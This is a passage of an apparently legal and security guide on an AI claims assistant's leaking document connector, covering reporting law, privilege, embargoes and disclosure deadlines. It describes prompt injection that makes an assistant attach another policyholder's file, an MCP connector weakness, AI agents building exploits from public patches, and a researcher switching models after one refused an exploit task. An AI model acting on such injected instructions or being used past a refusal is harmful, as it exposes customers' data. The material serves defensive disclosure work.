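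The newest duties come from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting article binds only manufacturers, according to the official text on EUR-Lex and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is too broad when it states that "all entities" must now report. The insurer uses the connector but doesn't make it, so it has no duty under this article. The vendor might not have one either, because the regulation covers software products and the remote processing they depend on, but generally not a service that customers only reach over the internet. The lawyers should therefore ask whether the vendor supplies the connector as a download, a hosted service or both.

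According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the reporting duty covers products within the regulation even if they were on the market before the rules applied, and it continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them.

In exceptional circumstances, the CSIRT that first receives a manufacturer's notification can delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries, for example while the parties are coordinating disclosure. This may address a manufacturer's concern that reporting to the authorities will spread knowledge of the vulnerability.

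### Changes made in 2026, and changes only proposed

Of the two EU laws called the Digital Omnibus, only Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, is in force. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The 15-day duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have no practical effect before those dates.

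The claims assistant may never come under it, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling. An insurer that let the same assistant set premiums would have to reassess whether it is covered. The amendment also gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or its corporate group, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office will receive serious-incident reports.

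The other Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR to give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* adds that the EU's data protection bodies also support a higher threshold for reporting. Companies could file reports under several laws through a single entry point, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. But Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) described this part as much more contested in May, and Parliament was still working on it in July, so compliance teams should keep the 72-hour deadline in their plans.

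In the US, five banking associations asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in April 2026 to rescind or narrow its rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents, as Gharia (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. Companies were still filing under the rule that summer. The guide *Cybersecurity Incidents* describes a notice that River Financial Corp filed on 25 June and then amended three times. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* stresses that the four-day filing period starts when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a fault in a vendor's product can fall under it.

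### The duty to report faults in components

None of the duties that apply today requires a client to tell a vendor about an unexploited fault in the vendor's product. The Cyber Resilience Act will change this for manufacturers. Article 13(6), as published on EUR-Lex, requires a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. The manufacturer must also address the vulnerability in its own product and, if it has written a fix, share the code or documentation with the maintainer.

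Whether this applies depends on what a company does with its software:

- An insurer that builds an assistant for its own staff doesn't put it on the market, so it isn't a manufacturer and has no duty under the article.
- If it sold the assistant to other insurers as a software product, it would be a manufacturer and would have to report a fault in the agent library to the library's maintainers.
- A vendor that sells a connector for customers to install would have to do the same for any library inside the connector.

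The duty begins on 11 December 2027, when most of the regulation starts to apply, according to ComplexDiscovery. Addleshaw Goddard notes that, apart from the reporting duties already in force, products on the market before that date generally come under the regulation only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. Many connectors now in use could therefore stay outside it for years.

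For manufacturers, the article would settle the worst dispute between client and testers, which is whether to report at all. A client that sells its system could still tell its red team to leave the reporting to the client, but the client would then have to report. The article sets no deadline and no minimum severity, so a small open-source project might receive many trivial reports from cautious compliance departments, though the duty to share a correction should help a little.

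The regulation also lets anyone, including a client or a tester, voluntarily report a vulnerability to a CSIRT or ENISA. The authorities must keep the information confidential, and reporting alone may not increase the reporter's liability. It is doubtful whether this would defeat a client's claim for breach of a confidentiality clause, and no court seems to have decided the point. These protections also apply only from the general date of December 2027. Until then, testers can report to the national coordinators that NIS2 requires each country to appoint, which must accept anonymous reports.

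### Who may speak?

After an incident, several people at the insurer have a good reason to write to someone outside it. If each describes the event from memory, the regulator and the vendor will receive different times and different numbers. The lawyers should give one person responsibility for each outside party and have everyone use the same page of facts:

- The incident lead speaks to the vendor, and the testers answer its engineers' technical questions with the lead's consent.
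- The data protection officer writes to the Irish Data Protection Commission.
- The compliance department writes to the Central Bank of Ireland, the insurer's financial supervisor.
- The American parent's securities lawyers decide whether to file a Form 8-K.
- The press office prepares a short statement and uses it only if a journalist calls.

A public filing need not break the embargo, because the SEC's rule doesn't require a company to disclose technical details of a vulnerability if doing so would hinder its response. Each notice should separate what the insurer has confirmed from what it is still checking.

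The lawyers should also consider the risk of insider trading. An employee or tester who knows of a serious unpublished fault may hold inside information about the insurer's parent, and about the vendor if its shares are listed. A short written instruction not to trade protects everyone who knows of the fault.

### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege lets a party withhold certain documents from its opponents in court. In the US, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. English law also protects legal advice, but it protects other documents only if litigation was their dominant purpose.

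An ordinary red-team report doesn't fit either category well. The client commissioned it to find faults, usually before there was any dispute, and would have wanted it even if nobody could sue. Sending a copy to a lawyer or printing "privileged" on the cover makes little difference.

In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a large data breach. The bank's law firm had engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the bank argued that the report was protected from disclosure. But the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, had first paid from a business budget, and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court thought that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. The retailer Target had more success with a similar argument in 2015, largely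 because it had run two separate investigations, an ordinary one into what had happened and another to help its lawyers advise it.

The insurer could keep its factual records separate from its legal analysis, as Target did. The testers' notes, the incident log and the report to the vendor should contain facts, and whoever writes them should assume that a judge may read them. The lawyers should put their assessment of who is liable in a separate document and share it with few people. If they need a technical expert for that assessment, they should hire one under a new contract.

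Even a valid claim of privilege protects only the communication, so the other firm's lawyers could still ask the tester what she saw on her screen at 14:05. If the insurer gave its lawyers' assessment to the vendor, it might lose privilege over that document, but the vendor doesn't need the assessment to repair the connector.

### Why the lawyers shouldn't hold up the response

Some companies let nobody act until the lawyers have approved every step. They understandably worry that if an engineer writes "we leaked medical records because we never checked the permissions", an opponent in a lawsuit could use it as an admission, even if the engineer was mistaken.

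This is a good reason to have a lawyer read the written report, but not to leave the connector on. Disconnecting it is not an admission of fault, and it limits the harm that someone might later claim damages for. The incident team should preserve the logs first if that takes only a minute or two, but it has no legal reason to wait longer.

The warning to the vendor also shouldn't wait for the lawyers. The facts in it aren't privileged, so delaying it preserves no legal protection. During the delay, the firm whose file leaked can't protect its patient. If that firm later sues, the insurer will have to explain why it waited until Friday to call about a leak it knew of on Tuesday.

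A workable rule lets the incident lead disconnect a component and phone its vendor without asking anyone. The lawyers then have one hour to comment on the first written notice. After that, the lead sends the notice unless a lawyer has given a specific written reason not to and a senior manager has accepted that reason.

### The insurer's position in two versions

In the first version, the connector returns a file from the second test account, and every name in it is invented. In the second, it returns the real patient's invoice, as it did on Tuesday.

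| | Only invented records | A real patient's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The vendor's consent covers the test | The first sight is probably lawful; a deliberate second attempt may not be |
| GDPR | No breach | The vendor informs the other firm, which has 72 hours; the insurer has its own 72 hours if its policyholders' files also leaked |
| DORA | No duty; the insurer may report a significant threat voluntarily | The insurer classifies the incident and records why; it reports only a major one |
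| The vendor's duties under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | No notice for a fault that only testers have used | Possible 24-hour warning, depending on how serious the leaks are and how the vendor supplies the connector |
| US securities rules | Nothing to file | The parent assesses materiality; one invoice is very unlikely to be enough |
| EU AI Act | No duty | No duty for the insurer at present |
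| Contracts | Only those that mention vulnerabilities | Also those that mention suspected incidents |
| Warning to the vendor | Within five working days under the model contract, sooner if severe | By telephone the same afternoon |

Even in the first version, the insurer must search the assistant's old answers for earlier leaks. If it had found the answer from nine days earlier that contained someone else's policy number, the second column would have applied, and the time limit for any notice would have started with that discovery.

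In the second version, DORA sets the insurer's first deadline. The insurer should finish classifying the incident by 14:15 on Wednesday, a day after the tester's call. One leaked invoice in an otherwise working service is unlikely to be a major incident, but hundreds might be, and so might a leak someone caused deliberately. The insurer should review the classification whenever the vendor reports more leaks.

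The data protection officer has until 14:15 on Friday to give notice. If the vendor still can't say by then whether any of the insurer's files reached other customers, the officer has to choose between an early notice that may prove unnecessary and a late one. The early notice is better when there are real grounds to think the insurer's own data leaked, because the insurer can correct the notice later. If there are no such grounds, the officer should record the decision to wait, the reasons for it and the time of the vendor's last answer.

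## Why is an unfixed fault kept out of public discussion?

By Friday a few dozen people may know about the fault in the connector, including the testers, the insurer's incident team and lawyers, and the vendor's engineers. None of them has told the public, although the files at risk include other people's medical invoices.

An unfixed fault is kept out of public discussion because the news would help attackers more than customers. Anyone who reads that the connector mixes up simultaneous requests can try to exploit this the same day, but customers can't correct the vendor's code. A customer could disconnect the connector, but only if it sees the news, knows that it uses the product and can manage without it. Most customers become safer only when there is a fix or a workaround (a change they can make themselves that blocks the attack without removing the fault).

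The argument for keeping an unfixed fault private holds only while attackers don't know about it and somebody is working on a fix. Much of the debate over embargoes in 2026 is about how often both conditions are still met.

### How little an attacker needs

When a project corrects open-source code in public, the fix can reveal the fault even if nobody describes it, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. The changed lines show where the fault was, and an added check shows which input used to get through. Skilled people have found faults this way for decades, but it used to take them days or weeks.

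*Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), by the security company Calif, describes a fault in the web server nginx that Calif reported on 10 March. The fix came out on 24 March. That same day, before any advisory had named the faulty module, an AI program that monitors public code changes used the fix to produce a proof of concept that crashed the server.

A fix in one product can also reveal a fault in another. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* reports that after nginx and Apache each fixed a flaw that let attackers exhaust a server's memory, Calif used their public changes to find the same flaw in Microsoft IIS, Envoy and Pingora. This is the usual reason for a joint embargo. Jericho (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that if one vendor releases its fix early, outsiders can study it and work out that the other vendor's customers are still exposed.

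Even a rough description of an unfixed fault may be enough for an attacker to find it, because it narrows down where to look. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) puts the cost of one AI search through a moderately sized codebase at about $30 or $150, depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know where to look might pay $3,000 to $15,000 to search a hundred libraries once each. With a hint that names the library, the attacker pays for only one search.

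### The cohttp case

The best-known example comes from cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. A web server should only serve files from one folder. Cohttp removed the sequences that lead out of that folder before decoding an alternative spelling of the slash, so an attacker who used that spelling could read other files.

According to OSV's official advisory, *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), Sapphire Livingstone reported the fault privately on 11 August 2026. The maintainers posted a proposed fix on a public website for review on 14 August and released it on 20 August.

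Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helped write the fix, gave a first-hand account of what happened in between in a post, and Willison (2026) quotes its main passage. Madhavapeddy would normally have considered a release within a week or two reasonable. But "within about ten minutes" his website was receiving requests that tried the encoded slash, and he concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code.

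He may well be right, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Attackers have tried this trick on web servers for years, and scanners send such requests to all kinds of sites. Logs from the weeks before the fix would show whether the ten minutes were unusual. A probe is also not a successful attack. The nginx case makes his explanation more plausible, because it shows at least one such watcher exists and works.

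His other observation is a bigger problem for embargoes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's finding that his own agents could build the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He also found that he could have done this well before the public patch. He used DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused the task. He had an advantage over most attackers because he knew that the rumour was true. An attacker who chases every rumour will waste money on false ones, but at these prices that may not deter them.

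The release on 20 August did not immediately protect every user. The maintainers' notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, warns that servers that control access by checking parts of a web address also need a change to their own code. The fault got its CVE record on 29 August, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026). Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* page lists the cohttp package as vulnerable in every listed release, with no fixed version. A company that relied on CVE records or on Debian for its updates would have been far behind the watchers.

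### From publication to attack

Java4Shell, a critical flaw in the Java software that runs many business servers, became public on 17 November together with Oracle's patch (Otto, *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, 2026). Calif, which discovered the flaw, lists JFrog's Artifactory among the products it could take over without logging in (*Java4Shell*, 2026). Two days after the patch, security firms were seeing exploitation attempts while Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes for their own products. No successful attack had been confirmed by then (Kovacs, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, 2026).

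The security company Pixee (2026) relays a report that attackers attacked SAP's Commerce Cloud within days of the release of its patch. AI agents also attract attackers quickly. For *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) set up a decoy that looked like a popular agent's gateway, and the first probes arrived within minutes of it going online. The study did not measure how quickly attackers respond to a published fault, but it shows that they were already scanning for such systems.

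Attackers sometimes exploit a fault before a patch is available. *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (Markovic, 2026) attributes one such campaign to a suspected Chinese espionage group. Cases like this explain how the mean time to exploitation can be negative. A reader's comment under Schneier's post cites M-Trends, an annual report from the security company Mandiant, for a mean of minus seven days, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch.

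A few very early exploits can make that average negative even if most come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine faults three days after the patch is published and a tenth 97 days before, the mean is minus seven days. The average also leaves out faults that nobody ever exploits. It is good evidence that attackers know about some faults before publication, but it doesn't show that they already know about a typical unpublished one.

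### What obliges people to keep quiet

Up to four different restrictions may apply to the insurer's connector, and they bind different people. These restrictions are often called "the embargo", as if it were a law.

| Source of the restriction | Whom it binds | What a breach may cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The testers and the client who signed it | Damages, or the loss of the client | A stranger who finds the same fault may speak |
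| Embargo agreement | Anyone who accepted early information on condition of silence | Exclusion from later embargoes, and damages if the agreement is a contract | Anyone who never accepted it may speak |
| Professional norm | Nobody in the legal sense | Reputation | People disagree about what the norm requires |
| Law | Everyone it covers | A fine or prosecution | It mostly covers particular acts, such as publishing a patient's invoice or supplying an attack tool |

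Clause 8 of the model contract binds the testers and the insurer but not the vendor, whose consent letter should contain a similar promise. Neither document binds a journalist who hears about the connector from a claims handler.

Embargoes depend heavily on trust, and parties break them. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes one breach first-hand. He works at Semgrep, a security company that had received advance notice of a serious vulnerability due to be announced within 24 hours. Its staff added detection to their product and wrote notices to customers. Then another company published a blog post on the vulnerability roughly six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

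He names neither the fault nor the company he accuses, so the company has had no chance to answer. He wrote the post on 17 November, the day Java4Shell became public, but doesn't say that this was the fault he meant. His post is good evidence that the breach happened, since his own employer had to deal with it, but it gives no evidence of attacks during the six hours.

According to the PHP Foundation's account, as related by Space Rogue, an earlier breach occurred in October, when the company Chainguard published software packages containing fixes for serious faults in PHP, a language behind many websites. The packages were ready to run and came out more than six hours before the agreed release, so anyone could have taken them apart to study the fixes. Checkmarx's *PHP2Noise* (2026) describes how alleged exploits and fake safety advice appeared within hours. A user with incomplete information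 may apply a useless remedy and wrongly believe the problem is solved.

### What people may still say

The testers and the insurer can still discuss AI security in public before the connector is fixed. A simple test for any statement they make is whether somebody who had never heard of the fault could have written it.

| Safe before the fix | Reveals too much |
|---|---|
| "Check that every file an assistant retrieves belongs to the case it is handling." | "We caught a document connector handing out other firms' files." |
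| A talk on planning tests of AI assistants, with examples from faults already fixed | A conference abstract called "When two insurers click at once" |
| "Our red team works with several software vendors." | "Big news about a connector you probably use. Details soon." |

The general advice in the first row was already good before the test began. The abstract in the second row names no product, but an attacker could learn from it what kind of customer to look for and what to try. A talk can be useful without such detail. For example, the abstract of *Coordinated disclosure is dead. Is it?* (Segitz, 2026) describes a history of disclosure and a discussion of how AI challenges it, and mentions no particular fault.

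Vendors have good reason to announce an upcoming security release, because customers can then have staff ready to install it. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) allows this if the notice gives only the date, and "never the component, the symptom, or the versions involved". It also warns against vague teasers, which invite people to look for the fault.

A public code change can reveal a fault just as a written description can. If the insurer writes its own fix for the open-source agent library, it should keep the fix out of any public copy of the code until the maintainers are ready. Even a harmless-looking title for the change, such as "separate the file memory of each customer", would describe a connector fault exactly.

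The people who have to act on the fault may be told privately what they need to know. They include the vendor, a coordinator, the insurer's incident team and lawyers, any regulator with a right to a report, and the firm whose file leaked. The claims staff only need to know that the connector is off and how to fetch files by hand. An internal chat channel with 400 members is too large to count as private.

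### When somebody else finds the same fault

Keeping a fault quiet does not protect against someone who finds it independently. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that many disclosure norms, including the company's own, were based on the assumption that such rediscovery was unlikely.

The older figures partly support that assumption. In 2017, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated that outsiders found about 6% of a privately held collection of faults within a year. Harvard's *Taking Stock*, published the same year, estimated 15% to 20% from public bug records. The two studies used very different collections, so they did not measure quite the same thing, and both came before AI models could search code.

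In early 2026, maintainers noticed more reports and more duplicates. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He added, in a remark Willison quoted in April, that duplicates now arrived daily, which had never happened before. Later that month Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that several independent groups using AI had found the same issue while it was still under embargo (quoted in Bachmeyer, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). In November Anthropic wrote that it was seeing a higher rate of rediscovery, and that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

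None of them gives a rate, so there is not yet a new figure to replace those from 2017. There is also some evidence on the other side. When Cloudflare points different models at the same code, each finds a different share of the bugs. APNIC's article describes replicating the discovery of a 27-year-old fault in the OpenBSD operating system, but Anthropic had already publicised that fault, and repeating a known discovery is much easier than starting from nothing.

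A simple model shows why the rate matters so much. If others find the fault at a constant rate r per year, the chance that at least one of them has found it after T years is

P = 1 − e^(−rT)

For a yearly chance p, r = −ln(1 − p). A yearly chance of 6% gives r ≈ 0.06, and 90% gives r ≈ 2.3, so a little over two other parties would find the fault in an average year. The inputs below are illustrations, and the 90% in particular is not an estimate.

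| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Chance within 30 days | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 17% | 43% |

In the top row, a fault is quite likely to stay secret for three months. In the bottom row, the chance of it staying secret that long is not much better than even, and shortening the period to one month cuts the risk of exposure by more than half.

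The weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. The OpenBSD fault went unnoticed for 27 years, and then a new generation of models made it possible to find in an afternoon. The rate for a given fault probably jumps whenever a better model comes out. It also differs widely between faults, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the connector, whose code outsiders can't read.

The formula counts every finder, and most of them may mean no harm. If one in four were an attacker, again as an illustration, the chance that an attacker finds the fault within 90 days would be 13% in the bottom row instead of 43%. Publishing the details today would raise it to nearly 100%. So a very high rate of rediscovery is a strong reason to fix a fault faster, but not to publish it immediately. Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly, since it shortened its private period but did not abolish it.

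### The case for publishing early

Some experienced people still think the embargo does more harm than good, at least for some faults. Their oldest argument is that users have a right to defend themselves. The insurer was able to disconnect the connector on Tuesday because it knew about the leak. The vendor's other customers could have done the same if anyone had told them.

This is a strong argument for telling those customers, but the vendor knows who they are and can write to them. Public notice is also a less reliable way to reach them than it seems. CISA gave US agencies three days to patch a flaw in Ray, a framework for running AI programs, because attackers were exploiting it. According to Pixee, the flaw had already been public for nine months by then.

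The argument for disclosure is much stronger once attacks have begun. In the vCenter case, a group of spies knew about the fault for months while their victims did not. If the insurer found in its logs that somebody was collecting files through the connector, continued silence would mainly keep the victims ignorant. Despite his anger, Space Rogue accepts that it is legitimate to break an embargo when attackers are exploiting the fault, when a vendor is concealing a dangerous fault, or when the agreement has become harmful to users. He expects whoever breaks it to explain why and take responsibility for the consequences.

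A warning can tell users about a fault without explaining how to exploit it. Pixee reports that the research firm watchTowr published the affected versions of a Citrix NetScaler product but withheld its exploit, because it thought that even the write-up would help attackers faster than defenders could schedule an update. That caution looks justified after the cohttp case, since a version number and the type of fault may be all an agent needs to exploit it. A warning issued during an attack should therefore put the workaround first and include as little as possible about the cause.

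Publication also puts pressure on vendors. Space Rogue, who has supported full disclosure for decades, remembers vendors that ignored reports or threatened to sue the people who sent them. Some replies are still slow. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, the company Wiz reported the first of the PHP faults on 24 August, and PHP acknowledged the reports four weeks later. But a threat to publish on a set date can create most of the same pressure, while giving the vendor's customers some protection until then. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for faults in widely used software, will publish after a set period whether or not a patch exists.

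The newest argument against secrecy is that it no longer works. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote in April that he was tempted to treat any fault found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to stop handling such faults under embargo. He was also short of time, and *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes processes "bursting at the seams" from the volume of reports. Smaller projects have the same trouble. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, wrote on Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in ten years and then more than 40 in a month, of which roughly three quarters contained something worth looking at.

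Bachmeyer argues that an embargo slows the repair, because fewer people are allowed to see the fault and help fix it. The delay is worth accepting if the embargo keeps attackers from learning of the fault. But if a public model found it, an attacker with the same model may already have found it too, and the maintainers have no way of knowing. He concludes that they should refuse the embargo and fix the fault quickly in the open.

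In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a poster signing as ROI AI (2026) replied that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure. The poster claimed to get good results by having language models search for engineers who describe faults in public. The poster may have been a sales bot, as Bachmeyer suspected, but that doesn't affect the argument. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat, Fox (2026) likewise argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust.

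Who is right seems to depend on where the code is. An open-source project has to publish its fix before most users can install it, so it has less to lose by working in public, especially if it can release within a day or two. The connector's vendor runs unpublished code on its own servers, so it can fix every customer's copy before anyone outside sees the change, and an attacker can't set an agent to read the code. The case for silence about the connector is therefore about as strong as it gets, provided the vendor is working on the fault.

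People have been breaking embargoes for years, as Jericho adds, but many of the breaks come late. Researchers had kept the Spectre and Meltdown processor faults private for months before that embargo collapsed six days early. The PHP fixes leaked a few hours before their release, which came 58 days after the first report. Those hours were dangerous, but the maintainers had needed most of the 58 days.

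### Faults that may never have a complete fix

The argument so far assumes that a fix will come. Prompt injection and some other behaviours of AI models may never have a complete fix, in which case an embargo that lasts "until the vendor has fixed it" would never end.

Permanent secrecy doesn't work either, because someone else may find the fault. If the yearly chance of rediscovery stays constant, a 6% chance grows to 46% over ten years, and a 90% chance grows to 99% over two. The yearly chance is probably high for faults that people can find by typing into a chat window.

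The parties therefore need a different event to wait for. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction makes the insurer's assistant attach another policyholder's file. Everybody in the field already knows that assistants can do this, so the general problem needn't be kept quiet. The testers could immediately publish the advice to narrow an assistant's permissions, which other companies can already follow. They should hold back the exact wording of the attack until the developer has had a fair chance to train against it, but they needn't wait for proof that no attack will ever work again.

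A prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a model is a harder case, because the people at risk are not the model's customers. They can't protect themselves by changing a setting, so publishing the prompt wouldn't help them. The testers can report what kind of restriction failed, on which models and how often, and show the prompt only to the developers and to researchers who need to check the result. That makes the claim harder for anyone else to verify, but withholding a prompt of this kind still seems justified.

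When a model's weights are open, a published attack will work on downloaded copies for as long as anyone runs them, but the people who run them still need a warning. The warning should name the affected version and recommend a replacement or a filter, but leave out any working example of the attack.

Weaknesses in a shared design fall somewhere in between. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* explains one that OX Security described in MCP. One of the protocol's standard ways of starting a connector runs whatever command it receives, and only afterwards checks whether the command started a genuine connector. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows a longer timetable for flaws that require a change to a specification. But if the maintainers consider the behaviour intended, no fix is coming, so the finder has no reason to wait for one. The finder should then give them a last chance to object and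 publish the weakness with the workaround, which in this case is to let the assistant start only commands from a fixed list.

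## How long does the silence last, and who may be told early?

An embargo normally ends when a fix is available or a deadline passes, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, a vendor can leave a fault unfixed for years with little consequence to itself, while its customers stay exposed. If the deadline is too short, the public learns of the fault before anyone can fix it.

How long the silence should last depends partly on how many organisations have to change something. The connector's vendor can correct its own servers within days. But if the fault is in a library that other products contain, the makers of those products need time too. Somebody has to tell them in confidence, and any of them might leak the finding.

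### Current deadlines

| | Time before publication if there is no fix | Wait between a fix and full technical details | If attackers are already using the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports up to 31 December 2026 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical faults, 45 for others | 30 days | 7 days |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |
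| CERT/CC | 45 days | No separate period | May publish earlier |
| Mindgard | 90 days in one passage, 30 in another | No separate period | May issue limited defensive advice before day 30 |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | No fixed period | May publish without the vendor's consent |

The deadline puts pressure on the vendor to fix the fault, and the wait after a fix gives customers time to install it. Under Anthropic's new periods, if a vendor fixes a serious fault on day 20, the full details stay private until day 50. Project Zero's last two figures come from the policy it adopted in 2021.

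CERT/CC counts its 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, which seems the right starting point. If the period began with the vendor's first reply, a vendor could postpone publication by never answering.

Mindgard's policy sets a 90-day deadline near the top, but further down it contradicts this by having the company publish 30 days after its first report. The shorter period may be meant only for vendors that don't respond, since it comes right after the rules about them, but the wording doesn't limit it to them. A vendor that receives a report from Mindgard should ask the company to confirm the publication date in writing.

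Since July 2025 Project Zero has also been trying out publicly naming the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after it reports a fault, without technical details. This is meant to alert companies that build on the product that a fix is coming. Naming the product was a reasonable risk when finding the fault again took an expert weeks, but it looks riskier now that an attacker can set an AI agent to search that product.

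None of these deadlines applies automatically to the insurer's test, so the insurer and its testers have to put their own date in Schedule 3 of the contract.

### Anthropic's change of November 2026

Anthropic announced its shorter periods on 16 November 2026, in response to the higher rate of rediscovery. Reports already open on 1 January 2027 keep their old deadlines. A serious fault that Anthropic reports on 31 December could therefore stay private until 31 March, while one it reports a day later is due for publication on 31 January.

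If a maintainer doesn't respond to the first report, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. For software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for faults that require a change to a specification, it will work out a timetable with the vendor. The new periods also don't cover faults that its AI has found and no person has reviewed. Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to those, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

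Some of Anthropic's serious reports are more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days before it publishes. Zorz observes that these faults have already outlasted a deadline three times as long. That is awkward for the policy, because it suggests either that many projects can't meet even a 90-day deadline or that Anthropic hasn't been enforcing it. Probably both are true, given how few of its reports to open-source projects had led to a known patch by early November.

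The burden falls on people who are already busy. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) launched a programme for open-source projects in June and noted that many maintainers had to sort through more reports with the same time and resources. Between 1 July and late October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

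Anthropic offers some help in return. Its reports will continue to include guidance and, where possible, a patch, and maintainers of critical projects can apply for free scans. It will also agree on a pace with a project before sending many findings at once. Agreeing on a pace may help the most, because the disclosure period starts only when a report arrives. A project with two maintainers could ask for five reports a month. The drawback is that faults Anthropic has not yet reported have no disclosure deadline, even though somebody else may find them.

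### When the vendor doesn't answer, disagrees or wants more time

A vendor's silence often has an ordinary cause, such as an unread mailbox or a maintainer on holiday. The insurer should telephone after two or three days and try its account manager as well as the security contact. Every message should repeat the planned publication date. Mindgard asks for an acknowledgement within 7 days and considers a vendor unresponsive after at least three attempts to reach it by several routes over at least 30 days.

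That is late to call a coordinator if publication is also due on day 30. Anthropic's 15 days work better, but they leave the coordinator only 15 more days for a serious fault. CERT/CC's period is 45 days, so if a finder with a 30-day deadline brings it in on day 15, that period could run until about day 60, a month after the finder meant to publish. The finder and coordinator should agree on one publication date when the coordinator takes the case.

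A coordinator has contacts and standing that may help it get an answer when a tester can't, and it can find out who else has the same fault. Longpre and colleagues list one coordinator, CERT/CC, as accepting reports about any organisation's systems, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms cover only those companies' own systems.

If the vendor still doesn't answer, the insurer keeps the connector off and starts looking for a replacement. On the agreed date, the coordinator or the testers publish a warning with the workaround. They can leave out the method of attack.

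A vendor may reply but deny that the fault exists. Many of these disputes end when the vendor's engineers see it happen, so the testers should offer to run their script on a call. A coordinator can also try to reproduce the fault. If the vendor sees the fault and still considers it harmless, the testers can ask whether it objects to publication. An objection would more or less admit the risk, since a vendor that believed the fault was harmless would have no reason to object.

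Requests for more time are harder to judge, because some are reasonable. Mindgard grants renewable extensions of up to 30 days if the vendor shows progress, such as a patch ready for testing or a rollout plan. A statement that the vendor is investigating would not qualify. Mindgard also makes allowance for models, which may need expensive retraining, provided that the developer protects users in the meantime with filters or similar measures. Any vendor that wants an extension should have to show how it will protect its customers during that time.

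### Upstream makers, other products and defenders

Suppose the connector's vendor traces the leak to an open-source library that keeps recent files in memory. The library's maintainers are upstream of the connector, so only they can fix the code for everyone. Two other companies that sell connectors containing the same library have to install the fix and send it to their own customers. Defenders, such as companies that sell firewalls, may be able to block attacks before a product is fixed.

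FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) advises vendors to find out before any emergency whose code they use and who uses theirs, to keep communication consistent, and to be ready to respond quickly if the news gets out early. People tend to skip the last step. A group that has agreed on a release date should also agree on what it will publish if the news gets out well before then.

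CERT/CC's Vultron, which Allen Householder described in 2022, is a more formal model of the same work. It tracks three things. Each participant has its own record of where it is with the report, from receiving it to closing it. The group has one embargo, which somebody proposes and the others accept, and which they can revise. The case itself is described by six yes-or-no facts:

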